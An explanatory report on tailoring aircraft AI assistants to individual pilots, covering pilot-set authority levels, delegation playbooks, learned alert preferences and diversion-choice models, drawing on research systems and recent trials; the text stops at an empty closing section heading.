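# Adapting an aircraft AI assistant to the individual pilot: methods, evidence and safety risks

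## What is an aircraft AI assistant, and what about it can be tailored to a pilot?

An aircraft AI assistant is software that informs, advises or acts for a pilot who remains responsible for the flight. It may search the aircraft's manuals, follow radio calls from air traffic control, monitor the instruments, propose a new route or fly part of the route itself. Personalisation means any change in its behaviour that depends on who is using it. For example, it might give one pilot short spoken messages and another text with reasons, or rank long runways first for a captain who has always picked them.

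Causse, Imbert and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Assistant in Aviation*, trace the idea of an aircraft AI assistant to CASSY, an experimental system of the 1990s that inferred what a pilot was trying to do and raised an alert when the pilot's actions did not fit the situation. Commercial interest has grown a good deal since then. Siff (2026), in *AI Comes to the Cockpit*, found more than a dozen companies working on AI products for the flight deck.

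### Assistant and autopilot

An autopilot holds a heading, an altitude or a path through the air. On many aircraft it takes its instructions from a flight management system, a computer that turns the flight plan into detailed commands. Breaking Defense (2025) noted that when air traffic control changes the plan, a human has to type in the change. Causse and colleagues distinguish conventional automation, which runs predefined functions on fixed logic, from an assistant, which tries to interpret the situation and the pilot's state and interacts with the pilot through speech, gesture or changing displays. This distinction reflects what designers are aiming for, but it is less clear in practice. HARVIS, one of the research systems in their review, also uses fairly fixed logic when it suggests abandoning a landing because speed or glide path has drifted outside set tolerances.

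EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety regulator, classifies AI systems by how they divide work between software and humans. At Level 0, the software gathers and analyses information with no link to a decision. At Level 1, augmentation and assistance, it helps a person take in information, analyse it or decide. At Level 2, which EASA calls human-AI teaming, the software makes decisions or acts by itself under human oversight. Level 3 is advanced automation with little or no human intervention in real time. Under the draft guidance that EASA (2026) released for comment in June, the human at this level may be at a remote site or absent. Assistants with a responsible pilot on board belong to Levels 1 and 2, for which EASA's detailed specifications are still proposals.

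### Five things that can differ from pilot to pilot

The pilot's identity could matter in a diversion after a system failure. *LeRAAT* (Schlichting, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2025) connects a large language model to the X-Plane flight simulator and stages such a case. An Airbus A320neo is cruising at about 32,000 feet between Miami and San Francisco when the pilot notices a fuel imbalance between the two wing tanks and calls up the assistant. The software collects the flight data, the weather and a list of nearby airports, fetches the ten most relevant passages from the aircraft's documents, and passes all of it to the model. The model flags a possible leak and ranks the airports by runway length, weather and distance.

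Three professional pilots flew this scenario and another with failed hydraulic pumps, and all three praised the ranking of airports. The advice was suited to the aircraft and the situation, but apart from a choice of font size, Schlichting and colleagues describe nothing that would have differed from one pilot to the next.

The display is the easiest thing to vary. With a suspected leak, one pilot may want to see three airports on a map, while another may want a table of runway lengths and fuel remaining on arrival. The amount of data shown matters as much as the layout. A later version of HARVIS proposes new routes after failures or in bad weather, and pilots told its developers that it sometimes increased their workload by showing too much data.

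The timing of alerts can be tailored to the pilot. LeRAAT starts automatically when the aircraft raises a master warning or caution, but in the fuel scenario the pilot spotted the problem unaided. An assistant could flag a slight imbalance for a pilot who wants early notice and wait longer for one who finds early notice distracting. The same applies to alerts about the pilot's own attention. FETA, an eye-tracking assistant, compares where a pilot looks with the scanning patterns of sixteen experienced airline pilots, and calls out "check speed" when the pilot hasn't looked at the airspeed for too long. Causse and colleagues report that in a simulator test with five professional pilots, FETA drew attention back to neglected instruments, but slightly increased workload and speed deviations in the simpler landings. FETA uses the same standard for every pilot, so one with an unusual but sound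 way of scanning would presumably get more alerts.

The stakes are higher when tailoring changes the plan that the assistant recommends. The rerouting version of HARVIS accounts for fuel, weather, runways, approach types, maintenance facilities and, if a passenger needs care, medical services. Fuel and runway length rule out some airports for any pilot, but two competent captains can reasonably choose differently among the rest. For example, no formula determines how many extra miles are worth flying to reach an airport with a maintenance base.

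An assistant also needs limits on what it may do unasked. After the leak, it might fetch the weather at four airports, load a new route, ask air traffic control for a clearance, or begin the turn. A pilot might let the assistant handle the weather and the route, but keep the radio and the controls. Merlin Pilot, an AI system that can fly the aircraft, illustrates such a limit. On a demonstration flight described in CNN's *AI is learning to fly airplanes*, the test pilot said "Authorize" and the aircraft began its turn.

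The way the assistant speaks can also be tailored. All three LeRAAT pilots asked for voice in place of text, and software that talks has a manner whether or not anyone designed one. For example, "Divert to Albuquerque now" sounds much more urgent than "Albuquerque may be worth considering." People call a stable manner, such as warmth, bluntness or caution, the assistant's personality, though the word doesn't imply an inner life.

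### Chosen, learned, or only for the moment

The simplest way to tailor an assistant to a pilot is through configured settings, which are behaviours that the pilot, the operator or the maker chooses explicitly. Engineers call systems that work this way adaptable. A learned preference is a behaviour that the assistant infers from what the pilot does or says. Engineers call systems that change themselves adaptive. A pilot profile is the stored set of one pilot's configured settings and learned preferences.

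The Cognitive Shadow, another system in the review by Causse and colleagues, learns how an individual pilot makes decisions. Three experienced pilots flew simulated unstable approaches and decided each time whether to continue or go around (break off the landing and climb away). The software inferred each pilot's decision rules from 15 variables describing the situation, then notified the pilot when a choice differed from the model's prediction, leaving the decision to the pilot.

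For the pilot with the suspected leak, settings and learned preferences might look like this:

| What varies | Configured setting | Learned preference |
|---|---|---|
| Display | The pilot asks for three airports at most | Fuel figures move to the top because the pilot always opens them first |
| Alerts | The pilot asks for notice of any imbalance, however small | Notices come later because the pilot keeps dismissing early ones |
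| Plan | The airline ranks its own maintenance bases higher | Long runways rise in the list because the pilot has repeatedly chosen them |
| Unasked action | The pilot allows route loading but no radio calls | The assistant fetches weather unprompted because the pilot always requests it |
| Speech | The pilot selects brief messages | Explanations shrink because the pilot interrupts them |

When the assistant learns a pilot's preferences, the pilot does not have to fill in a long form. However, the pilot may not know that a learned preference exists, whereas anyone can look up a setting.

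Much research on adaptive systems studies how to adapt to how busy the pilot is at the moment, rather than to the individual pilot. *AdaptiveCoPilot* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2025), for example, uses sensors under a virtual reality headset that shine near-infrared light into the scalp to measure changes in blood oxygen at the front of the brain. A classifier uses this signal to label the pilot's working memory, attention and perception each as underload, optimal or overload. Microsoft's Phi-3 language model then uses the labels, the current checklist step and the direction of the pilot's gaze to choose the form of the next hint, which can be a virtual hand pointing at the right control, a spoken instruction, a text window or a mixture of these. An overloaded pilot gets mainly the hand and only essential information, while an underloaded pilot gets more detail through more channels.

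The sensors need calibration for each wearer, but the rules for choosing hints are the same for everyone, and the design doesn't include a record of a pilot's preferences between sessions. True personalisation would treat a novice and a veteran differently even when they had the same readings at the same step.

Wen and colleagues tested the system with eight licensed pilots: five recreational flyers, two with fighter and instructing backgrounds, and one Black Hawk helicopter pilot. Each worked through nine preflight procedures in a virtual Black Hawk cockpit under three conditions: with a paper checklist alone, with hints in a random form, and with adaptive hints. According to the sensors, the pilots' working memory was in the optimal state more often with adaptive hints than in either other condition. Attention did not change, and random hints did better than adaptive ones for perception.

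The study found no significant difference in completion times (p = 0.30 against the checklist), although its abstract claims that adaptive guidance shortened them and Causse and colleagues repeat the claim in their review. Pilots made about a third fewer errors with the checklist alone than with adaptive guidance (p = 0.02), and Wen and colleagues suspect that the hints made people complacent. The study tested only eight pilots, on a ground task in a headset, so it cannot establish what would happen in flight. The pilots mostly liked the system even though they were less accurate with it, which is a reason not to take approval in an interview as evidence of safety.

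### What current assistants do

Personalisation is hard to find in the assistants now being tested. Collins Aerospace and Boeing developed one of these assistants, AIR-DA (the Airborne Digital Assistant), in the EU-funded JARVIS project. The German Aerospace Center (DLR, 2025) tested it with 21 commercial pilots in a cockpit simulator between 29 September and 30 October 2025. Each pilot flew three situations, once with the assistant and once without. During taxi and take-off, AIR-DA tracked radio exchanges with air traffic control and helped with instructions and clearances. In the cruise it supported the pilot's awareness and decisions, and towards the end of the flight it helped prepare the arrival.

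The researchers recorded eye movements and strategic decisions, measured workload and asked about trust. They also wanted to know how much pilots need to be told about the AI before they will trust it. DLR announced the study before evaluating the data, and the European Commission's summary, CORDIS's *Testing a new digital assistant for pilots*, contains no findings either. Neither account describes tailoring to the individual pilot. AIR-DA is meant to automate more of the work on the flight deck and, according to CORDIS, thereby help make flying with a reduced crew or a single pilot possible.

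The US Air Force trial took place in a real aircraft. Beach reports in *Stanford researchers and Air Force partner to test AI copilots* that 24 pilots of the Air Force Test Pilot School flew a Learjet 25 through two custom scenarios, once without an assistant and once with one on an iPad. The assistant searches checklists and manuals and returns guidance within seconds. It comes from the same Stanford laboratory as LeRAAT, though nobody has said that the two share code. The team was still analysing the results when FlightGlobal covered the trial, and planned to publish them in a paper. One member of the test team told Stanford that the flights had helped him understand what information pilots trusted and which follow-up questions they asked under pressure. Records of what pilots trusted and asked could show how much they differ in using the same tool, but test pilots evaluate unfamiliar equipment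 for a living, and airline crews may respond to it differently.

Merlin Pilot does more than give advice. On a flight described by CNN, it listened to a mock air traffic controller, answered over the radio in a computerised voice and flew a Cessna Caravan's approach down to touchdown while a test pilot supervised. Breaking Defense reported that Merlin, the company that makes it, had tried its "aircraft-agnostic" AI on five types of plane and designed it to plug into an existing control system. Merlin has adapted the system to different aircraft, but nothing in these reports suggests that it flies differently for different pilots.

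Newer assistants look much the same in this respect. Beacon AI's Murdock reads data from the avionics and advises the crew without taking control. The company says Murdock logged 20 flight hours aboard Air Force tankers in August and September 2026 (Anews, 2026, *US Air Force tests AI-powered pilot assistant aboard military aircraft*). SyberJet plans an assistant called SyberPilot for its next light jets. *SyberJet Unveils AI-Assisted Cockpit System* (Ryan, 2026) quotes a company test pilot who promised automation that anticipates the pilot's needs, in a cockpit "more familiar to everyone". An assistant can anticipate what pilots generally need without knowing which pilot is flying, and making a cockpit familiar to everyone is closer to standardising it than personalising it.

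### Why airlines standardise, and why pilots still differ

Airlines have good reasons to standardise how pilots work. Two pilots may meet for the first time shortly before departure, and standard operating procedures, the operator's written instructions for flying, let them work together at once by setting out who does what, in which order and in what words. The procedures also expose mistakes, because a pilot who knows what should happen next can see when it doesn't. Crew resource management is the accompanying training in communication, shared decisions and the duty to challenge a colleague's error. Wen and colleagues define it more widely as training to use hardware, software and people effectively so as to minimise errors, which would include using an assistant. If the assistant follows the captain's profile, the first officer must also know that profile to notice when something is wrong.

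Predictability is how well a pilot can tell in advance what the assistant will do in a given situation. Language models are not especially predictable even without personalisation. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026), a test of language models on emergency procedures in a simulated cockpit, found that the models left out steps across repeated runs. It also found actions that suited aircraft in general but not the specific aircraft.

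Calibrated trust means relying on the assistant as much as its reliability for the task at hand justifies. LeRAAT had runway lengths but no notices about closures and other temporary hazards, so a pilot with calibrated trust would accept the runway length it gave but check elsewhere that the runway was open. EASA warns that operators may trust an AI system too much or too little.

Pilots still differ in experience, habits and the kind of flying they do. A retired fighter pilot told Wen and colleagues that pilots vary in flying style and endurance, and that no single approach would suit them all. Two Black Hawk experts thought that experienced crews would not use step-by-step guidance in regular operations, though trainees might gain a lot from it. One of them said more frequent cues would be fine for leisure flying. These are the opinions of a few people, and that study did not measure whether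 adapting to such differences makes flights safer.

In a small test with three pilots, the Cognitive Shadow's models of individual pilots predicted about 89% of go-around decisions and its group model predicted 100%, according to Causse and colleagues. Knowing the individual therefore seems to have added nothing. However, airlines set criteria for going around and train pilots intensively in it. Choosing a diversion airport leaves much more to the captain's judgement, so the result may not apply there.

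## How can pilots set an assistant's behaviour themselves?

Pilots rarely make all the choices about an assistant's settings. The maker decides which behaviours can vary. The operator, such as an airline or an air force, narrows that range to fit its procedures, and may write the standing instructions that set a language model's manner. The pilot then chooses from the options that remain.

In *Optimizing Decision Making in Aviation* (2024), Hentati, Letouze and colleagues showed six airline pilots a mock-up of a rerouting assistant that divides the choices in this way. The pilot ranks three aims on a triangle: passenger comfort, airline profit and "pilot cognitive comfort" (sparing the pilot mental effort). A separate grey bar shows safety fixed at 100%, because the assistant may only propose routes that bring the aircraft down safely with at least the legal minimum of fuel. An airline could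 also fix the weight given to profit, so that all its captains would trade comfort against cost in the same way.

Pilots can make these choices at different times. *From Associate Systems to Augmented Cognition* (Miller and Dorneich, 2006) reviews two decades of military pilot aids, many of which Miller had worked on. In these programmes, pilots could authorise an action before the mission, just before the software carried it out, or at some other point in flight. They gave most authorisations on the ground, where a pilot has time to think but doesn't yet know what will go wrong.

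The designer also has to decide where to store the pilot's profile. If the settings stay in the aircraft's memory, they also apply to the next pilot unless someone resets them. If the profile is on the pilot's tablet or the airline's servers, the pilot can use it in different aircraft, but someone has to load it before each flight, and each aircraft's software has to interpret every setting identically. Either way, the aircraft needs a standard configuration to use when a profile fails to load.

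### What pilots could set in the military programmes

The Pilot's Associate, an assistant for single-seat fighters, let pilots control how much it could do by authorising specific behaviours, generally before take-off. In the mid-1980s, the US Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded Lockheed and McDonnell Douglas to develop it. The software assessed the situation, planned responses and adapted the cockpit displays. It inferred the pilot's intentions from the mission plan and the aircraft's capabilities.

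Both teams had demonstrated a full mission in simulation by 1991, but Miller and Dorneich give no measurements from these demonstrations. They recall that most programmes of this kind had to deal with mistrustful, risk-averse pilots, and that designers came to treat explicit control over the software as essential.

The US Army's Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, a programme of nearly $80 million that ran from 1995 to 1999, developed an assistant for two-pilot attack and scout helicopters. Its Cockpit Information Manager selected what each screen showed and assigned tasks to the pilot, the copilot or the software. *User Acceptance of an Intelligent User Interface* (Miller and Hannen, 1999) describes how, before a mission, a designer used a data-entry tool to record the pilots' preferences for dividing tasks, for symbols and for the position of pop-up windows. The software read these preferences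 from a database in flight.

The crew might, for example, have approved three ways of sending a spot report, a short message about an enemy sighting. The copilot could write it, the software could write it for the copilot to approve, or the software could send it on its own. The software could only use methods the crew had approved in advance, but it weighed any strong preference among them against other considerations, including how busy the pilots were. If a pilot had asked to write the reports, the software might therefore still write them in a busy moment, provided the crew had approved that option. Anyone filling in a pilot profile needs to know which settings are firm limits and which are preferences the software can override.

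The software also inferred what the crew was doing. Its sensors could not detect small-arms fire, so it looked for a pattern of evasive turns, weapon movements and radio calls that suggested the crew was under attack. It could then swap a navigation display for one that showed threats. Each pilot had four small buttons that displayed the software's current inferences: the phase of the mission and the most important task for the pilot, the copilot and the software. The pilot could correct a wrong inference by pressing a button. Earlier associates had given pilots no such direct way to see and correct the software's inferences.

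Four two-person crews flew realistic missions with the system in Boeing's simulator in February and March 1998. Miller and Hannen reported the crews' opinions and left the performance data for a later paper. The designers had the impression that pilots accepted the system well, even when it made mistakes. More than 90 test flights in a modified Apache Longbow followed. The crews were military, had trained together and followed well-rehearsed procedures. Airline pilots who meet shortly before departure would have less chance to agree on settings or learn each other's settings.

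German researchers relied more on inference. CASSY, the 1990s assistant that compared a pilot's actions with the situation, could propose corrections and adjusted its own level of autonomy. Its military successor, CAMA (Crew Assistant for Military Aircraft), had separate software components for navigation, communication and threats. CAMA intervened when the mission strayed from its plan, a threat appeared or workload peaked, and it could act early to prevent a dangerous manoeuvre.

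Causse and colleagues report that CAMA improved safety, mission effectiveness and pilots' situational awareness in simulations, but their review gives no figures. They do not describe a settings menu for either system. They say pilots kept their authority by accepting or rejecting the assistant's proposals, so these trials offer little evidence about how pilots might configure an assistant.

### Six levels of authority

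Britain's Cognitive Cockpit project turned permission into a scale. Taylor, Brown and Dickson (2002), in *From Safety Net to Augmented Cognition*, set out a scheme called PACT, for pilot authorisation and control of tasks. The pilot assigns each task one of six levels:

| Level | Name | What the software may do | What the pilot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Commanded | Nothing | Decides and acts alone |
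| 1 | At call | Give advice when asked | Asks, decides and acts |
| 2 | Advisory | Give advice unasked | Accepts or rejects the advice, then acts |
| 3 | In support | Give advice, then act once authorised | Authorises the action |
| 4 | Direct support | Announce an action and carry it out unless stopped | Can revoke the action |
| 5 | Automatic | Act without asking | Can interrupt |

Levels can come from the pilot's stored defaults or from pre-flight planning. In the air, the pilot can change them by voice, touchscreen or buttons on the throttle and stick. The software can also change a level itself, but only under rules the pilot has agreed to. Taylor and colleagues call these agreements contracts. The contracts make the system partly adaptive, and researchers dispute how far software should change its own behaviour in flight.

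One contract in the demonstration covered chaff, the material an aircraft releases to confuse enemy radar. The default was level 5, so the software released chaff without asking. Once less than 30% remained, the level could drop to 4, 2 or 0, as the pilot had ruled out levels 3 and 1. The pilot could also view the conditions for any change.

In a scenario by Taylor and colleagues, a single-seat jet is flying home from an attack when two missiles explode nearby. The aircraft starts to leak fuel and can no longer climb above 20,000 feet. The pilot has set rerouting at level 2, so the software shows two routes on a map and recommends one. The pilot asks for details of both, then picks the recommended route.

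The software then detects signs of stress and several tasks the pilot hasn't carried out. Under the agreed rules, it raises the release of flares from level 3 to level 4, so it will release them unless the pilot objects. It lowers missile-avoidance manoeuvres from level 3 to level 2, because fuel is short and a violent turn would use more. When the pilot asks why the levels have changed, the display reads "Reduced pilot capacity".

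An RAF test pilot flew the missile attack and the rerouting repeatedly and successfully. Taylor and colleagues then added an episode of spatial disorientation, in which the pilot loses track of the aircraft's attitude or motion, and worked through it on paper. They had made the mission too hard for a pilot without such help, but they report no flights without it for comparison. The demonstration showed that one expert could operate the scheme in a fast-moving situation, but it did not measure how much the scheme helped.

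### Calling a play

A pilot who sets a level for every task must make many small decisions. Christopher Miller and the psychologist Raja Parasuraman proposed a way to group these decisions, modelled on a sports team's playbook. A coach calls a play by name, and the players already know the steps. *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation* (Miller, 2005) works through an example for an uncrewed aircraft.

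The operator calls the play "Overfly target". The software breaks this into smaller tasks, including getting an aircraft airborne, flying it to the target and taking a picture. It then divides the flight to the target into a series of waypoints. The operator can leave all of this to the software or constrain any part of it, for instance by naming the aircraft or ruling out a route. A planning program fills in whatever the operator left open and submits the finished plan for approval. An operator who wants closer control can skip the play and order each waypoint separately.

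Miller then adds a seven-step scale of authority. At the first and highest step, the software decides and acts without reporting back. At the second, it must report what it did. At the third, it acts unless the operator overrides it, and at the fourth, it acts only after the operator approves. At the fifth, it recommends a plan and the operator decides who will carry it out. At the sixth, which has no counterpart in PACT, the operator makes the plan and the software criticises it. At the seventh, the operator delegates nothing.

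Parts of one play can have different levels, so the software might need approval to choose an aircraft but be free to choose the route. Miller also treats the resources the software may use as a separate choice. For example, an airline captain could let an assistant plan a detour around a storm as long as the detour used no more than 300 kilograms of extra fuel.

*A Flexible Delegation-Type Interface Enhances System Performance in Human Supervision* (2005) tested a simple playbook in three experiments. Participants used up to eight simulated robots to capture an opponent's flag, with automated plays, manual waypoints or both. As the title states, the flexible interface improved overall system performance. However, the experiments did not involve flying, and calling a play would probably save less work for a crew flying one aircraft than for someone directing eight robots.

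### An engine failure under three settings

Suppose an airliner captain sets three rules for the assistant. It may retune the radios without being asked, which is level 4 on the PACT scale if it announces each change first. It may propose a diversion but not load it into the flight management system, which is level 2. It must never silence a warning, which is level 0.

The right engine fails during cruise. A chime sounds and a warning light comes on. The assistant cancels neither, and the first officer cancels the chime once the pilots agree which engine has failed. The aircraft can't hold its altitude on one engine, so the captain begins a descent and the first officer starts the checklist.

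The assistant now lists three airports with their distances, runway lengths and weather. The captain picks the second. Under the captain's setting the assistant can't load the route, so the first officer has to stop the checklist and type it in. Typing it in gives the crew another chance to spot a mistake, but adds work when they are busiest. At level 3, the assistant would have loaded the route as soon as the captain agreed.

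If neither pilot had responded to the list, the assistant would have done nothing more. Similarly, in the Cognitive Cockpit scenario, the software suggests dropping the external fuel tanks, and when the pilot doesn't react, the task stays pending.

The radio setting causes a different problem. A few seconds before the failure, the controller had told the crew to change frequency. The assistant announces the new frequency and tunes it just as the captain begins to report the failure on the old one, cutting off an urgent call. The captain had chosen this setting with a quiet cruise in mind. A contract could prevent this by dropping the radios to level 3 after any engine failure, but only if someone had thought of this case beforehand.

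The ban on silencing warnings should also cover hiding or delaying them. The Cockpit Information Manager removed less important symbols from crowded displays, and an assistant that did the same could leave the warning chime on but hide the engine readings. If the rule is meant to apply to every pilot on every flight, having the maker build it in is safer than relying on each pilot to remember to set it.

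With a playbook, the captain could call "Divert" and ask for a runway of at least 2,500 metres and a route clear of thunderstorms. The captain would still have to specify whether a pilot or the assistant loads the route. At Miller's "recommend" step, the operator may hand the accepted plan back to the software to carry out, whereas PACT's level 2 leaves that work to the pilot. Two assistants with a setting labelled "recommend" could therefore behave differently after the captain agrees.

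### Settings in current avionics

Products now on the market offer simpler choices. Honeywell unveiled its Anthem flight deck in 2021, and NBAA (2025), the US trade association for business aviation, describes what the company says it can do. Pilots can choose how the displays are arranged. Anthem also predicts what the pilot will enter next. When a pilot starts typing into the scratchpad, a space for entries that don't yet have a destination, the software uses the context to find the right field and brings it up. A feature called PilotPredict fills in items such as airspeed, heading and radio frequency.

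Only the display preferences are clearly personal. Honeywell attributes the scratchpad predictions to context, and nothing in NBAA's account suggests that Anthem learns one pilot's habits. It is also unclear from the account whether a predicted frequency takes effect when the pilot confirms it (level 3 on the PACT scale) or unless the pilot changes it (level 4).

Honeywell calls the technology "deterministic AI", meaning that the same input under the same conditions always gives the same output. This helps engineers test the software. But a pilot's settings are among those conditions, so two pilots who type the same thing could see different results. A pilot therefore needs to know which settings are active to predict the result. A Honeywell director cited demonstrations and customer sessions with "very positive" feedback as evidence that Anthem works well. NBAA gives no figures for errors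 or workload.

### What the control costs

Taylor and colleagues argue that automation becomes more predictable when pilots choose how much of each task it may do. This is plausible, since a pilot who has set diversions to level 2 knows that the route won't change by itself. The benefit depends on the pilot having had time to choose the setting and remembering it later.

Setting up a profile can quickly become a lot of work. A profile that covers twenty tasks takes twenty decisions, or forty with one contingency for each task. Designers of the military associates followed the rule that controlling the software must take less effort than it saves. The Army programme had a designer enter the preferences, which spared the crew some work, but an airline with thousands of pilots would need a quicker method. Good defaults would help, as would plays that settle many details at once.

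Forgotten settings are already a problem in ordinary avionics. Genesys Aerosystems' *IDU-680 EFIS Software Version 8.0K (Rotorcraft)* (2019), a guide to a set of helicopter displays, notes that a waypoint the pilot has just created may not appear on the screen, depending on the menu settings. A pilot who had hidden such waypoints weeks earlier, or had taken over the aircraft from someone who had, could easily conclude that the entry had failed. Forgetting a setting that governs what an assistant may do by itself could be more serious. The Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate kept its current inferences in view on the four buttons, and an assistant could likewise display its active permissions. In a two-pilot cockpit, that would also let the first officer see what the captain had allowed.

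Pilots can avoid making some choices too early by setting their priorities when the problem arises, as in the rerouting mock-up. Hentati and colleagues compared three versions of it on an imagined flight from Marseille to Munich in bad weather. One always offered three routes, another offered a single route when the threat was minor, and the last offered two routes that balanced the pilot's priorities differently. The pilots rated all three versions as useful but tended to prefer the one that always offered three routes.

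The pilots decided fastest with the version that could offer a single route, but Hentati and colleagues suspect that they sometimes accepted it just because it was there. When ranking their aims, the pilots understood passenger comfort and profit well, but found it harder to judge how prioritising "pilot cognitive comfort" would change a route. A pilot who can't tell what a setting will change gains little control from it. Both findings are only tendencies, because they come from six pilots talking through a mock-up.

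## How does an assistant learn what a pilot prefers?

An assistant could try to infer pilots' priorities from what they do, instead of asking pilots to rank them. It might use their responses to its alerts, their choices between airports, or recordings of how they fly. Each kind of evidence calls for a different method.

### Learning when to warn

In *Design and Validation of Learning Aware HMI For Learning-Enabled Increasingly Autonomous Systems*, Ganeriwala, Jones and colleagues (2025) built an agent that learns when a pilot wants a warning about an unreliable position sensor. They intended it for short flights over cities, where GPS can be wrong between tall buildings. The aircraft also works out its position from an inertial measurement unit (IMU), which tracks its movements, and from LIDAR, which measures distances with laser light. The agent compares the three positions to find out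 which sensor has drifted.

The agent sorts each error into one of four ranges: normal, level 1, level 2 and safety. It never warns in the normal range and always warns in the safety range. In levels 1 and 2, it learns separately for each sensor whether the pilot wants a warning. If it learns the wrong preference, it can fail to warn about a moderate error but will still warn about a severe one, provided the designers set the boundary of the safety range correctly.

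The agent runs on Soar, a general framework for software that makes decisions by applying rules. It uses reinforcement learning, which means it tries actions and comes to favour those that earn a reward. The agent receives +1 when the pilot accepts an alert and -1 when the pilot rejects one.

The display shows the pilot what the agent has learned. A map marks the aircraft's position according to each sensor, so the pilot can see how far the sensors disagree. A bar beside a warning icon is divided into the error ranges, with a section colored red if the agent will warn in that range and green if it won't. If a section is green where the pilot wants a warning, the pilot knows that the agent has learned the wrong thing. The pilot corrects the agent by accepting or rejecting later alerts, whereas the crew using the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate could correct a wrong inference with a button.

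Ganeriwala and colleagues connected the agent to the X-Plane flight simulator and used a script in place of a human pilot. In the learning trials, they introduced random sensor errors, and the script rewarded or punished each of the agent's decisions to warn or stay silent. In the testing trials, the error grew step by step until it reached the safety threshold. They report that the agent learned the scripted pilot's preferences.

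It is hard to tell which preferences it was supposed to learn. According to the description of the experiment, the scripted pilot wanted a warning whenever the error reached level 2, which begins at an error value of 9. A table in the same paper gives different preferences:

| Sensor | Level 1, by the table | Level 2, by the table | By the scripted rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPS | Warn | Don't warn | Warn at level 2 only |
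| LIDAR | Warn | Warn | Warn at level 2 only |
| IMU | Don't warn | Don't warn | Warn at level 2 only |

No row of the table matches the rule. The GPS row is also odd, since few pilots would want to hear about a small error but not a larger one. The learned scores don't resolve the mismatch, because the agent gave warnings about low IMU errors a score of 0.95 and warnings about low LIDAR errors a score of -1.00, which is the reverse of the table if "low" means level 1. The study shows that such an agent can be built and that rewards change its behaviour, but not that it can learn from a person, who gets tired and changes their mind. Ganeriwala and colleagues leave adapting to different pilots for future work.

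### What five rejected alerts do

A simple version of the learning rule shows how quickly such an agent can change. The numbers that follow are illustrative and don't come from the study. Let Q be the agent's estimate of how the pilot will receive a level 1 GPS warning, where 1 means certain acceptance and -1 certain rejection. After each answer, the agent receives a reward r and updates its estimate:

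Q becomes Q + a(r - Q)

The learning rate, a, sets how far one answer moves the estimate. Suppose a is 0.2, Q starts at 0, and the pilot rejects five warnings in a row, so r is -1 each time. The first rejection takes Q to -0.20. The second moves it a fifth of the remaining distance to -1, which gives -0.36. The next three take it to -0.49, -0.59 and -0.67. If staying silent has a value of 0, the agent now ranks silence above warning.

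The pilot then needs to accept three warnings in a row to bring Q back above zero. With a learning rate of 0.5, one acceptance would cancel all five rejections. A high rate lets the agent adapt quickly when the pilot's preferences change, but makes its behaviour depend heavily on the pilot's last answer.

An agent that always takes the action with the higher value could stop warning after a few rejections and never learn that the pilot has changed their mind. In the experiment, the script gave feedback when the agent stayed silent as well as when it gave an alert, but a real pilot will rarely notice a missing warning, let alone comment on it.

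Reinforcement learning usually deals with this by exploring, or sometimes trying the action that looks worse. Ganeriwala and colleagues tested several ways to explore, including Boltzmann selection, in which a "temperature" controls how often the agent explores. With Q at -0.67 for warning and 0 for silence, the agent would warn roughly one time in three at a temperature of 1, and one time in thirty at 0.2. Exploration is harmless in a simulator, but in flight it means giving a pilot warnings that the agent predicts they will reject, or withholding warnings that it predicts they will want.

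### When the pilot doesn't answer

When the pilot doesn't respond to an alert, the agent receives neither +1 nor -1, so it learns nothing. After five seconds without a response, it can switch to a reliable sensor by itself, but only if the error is "within a safety threshold". The paper uses almost the same words for the range in which the agent always warns, so the rule may cover only severe errors.

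Before the simulations, Ganeriwala and colleagues checked the design mathematically. They specified what each part of the system, including the pilot, had to do and what it relied on the other parts to do. They then used a program called AGREE to check whether the system would meet its overall requirements if every part met its specification. One requirement lets the aircraft keep using an unreliable sensor only in three cases: the pilot has disagreed with the agent's assessment, the sensor has only just become unreliable, or no reliable sensor was available one step earlier.

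They then used a second tool, AMASE, to introduce a fault in which the pilot doesn't answer. AMASE found a two-step failure. In the first step, the sensor in use has a level 1 error, the agent judges it unreliable, and a reliable sensor is available, but the pilot says nothing. In the second, the error has grown to level 2, the pilot is still silent, and the aircraft is still using the bad sensor. None of the three exceptions applies.

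In later simulations, the agent switched sensors without any input from the pilot. But if the five-second rule covers only severe errors, the automatic switch wouldn't prevent this failure, in which both errors are moderate. Ganeriwala and colleagues don't report repeating the formal check with the switch included. Their model also covered only the messages between pilot and agent, not the learning algorithm, so it can't show whether the agent will learn the right lesson from those messages.

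### Learning priorities from choices

An alert requires only a yes-or-no decision, but a diversion involves several conflicting aims. Zhang (2024) notes in *Beyond Recommendations* that most diversion decisions have no inherent right or wrong answer.

A common way to learn a pilot's priorities is to score every option. The software rates each airport from 0 to 1 on each criterion, multiplies each rating by a weight, and adds up the results. The weights represent the pilot's priorities. Suppose a passenger has fallen ill and the aircraft can safely reach two airports. The numbers in this example are invented.

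| Criterion | Weight | Airport A | Airport B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to landing | 3.0 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Fuel on arrival | 2.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Weather | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Runway | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Passenger care | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| **Weighted score** | | **6.3** | **7.0** |

Airport A is closer, while B has better weather, a longer runway and a large hospital nearby. B wins by 0.7. People don't always pick the option with the higher score, so a logistic choice model turns the difference into a probability:

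Probability of choosing B = 1 / (1 + e^-(score of B - score of A))

B's lead of 0.7 points gives it a probability of about 67% of being chosen. Equal scores would give 50%, and a lead of 3 points would give 95%. The software learns the weights by searching for the set that makes the pilot's past choices most probable.

Now suppose the captain picks A. The software raises the weights of the criteria on which A was better and lowers the others. Each change is proportional to the gap between the two airports on that criterion and to how surprising the choice was. With a step size of 1, the weight for time rises from 3.0 to about 3.3 and the weight for fuel from 2.0 to 2.1. The weights for weather and runway each fall by about 0.3, and the weight for passenger care falls from 1.5 to 1.1. If the same two airports came up again, the model would give B a probability of only 53%.

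The weight on passenger care fell the most, but the captain may have chosen A for the passenger's sake, judging that landing soon mattered more than landing near a large hospital. The software counted the choice as a preference for speed because its designers had listed time and care as separate criteria. This one choice moved all five weights, but it doesn't show which criteria the captain had in mind. Only further choices between airports that differ in other ways could show that.

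### What DLR learned from airline pilots

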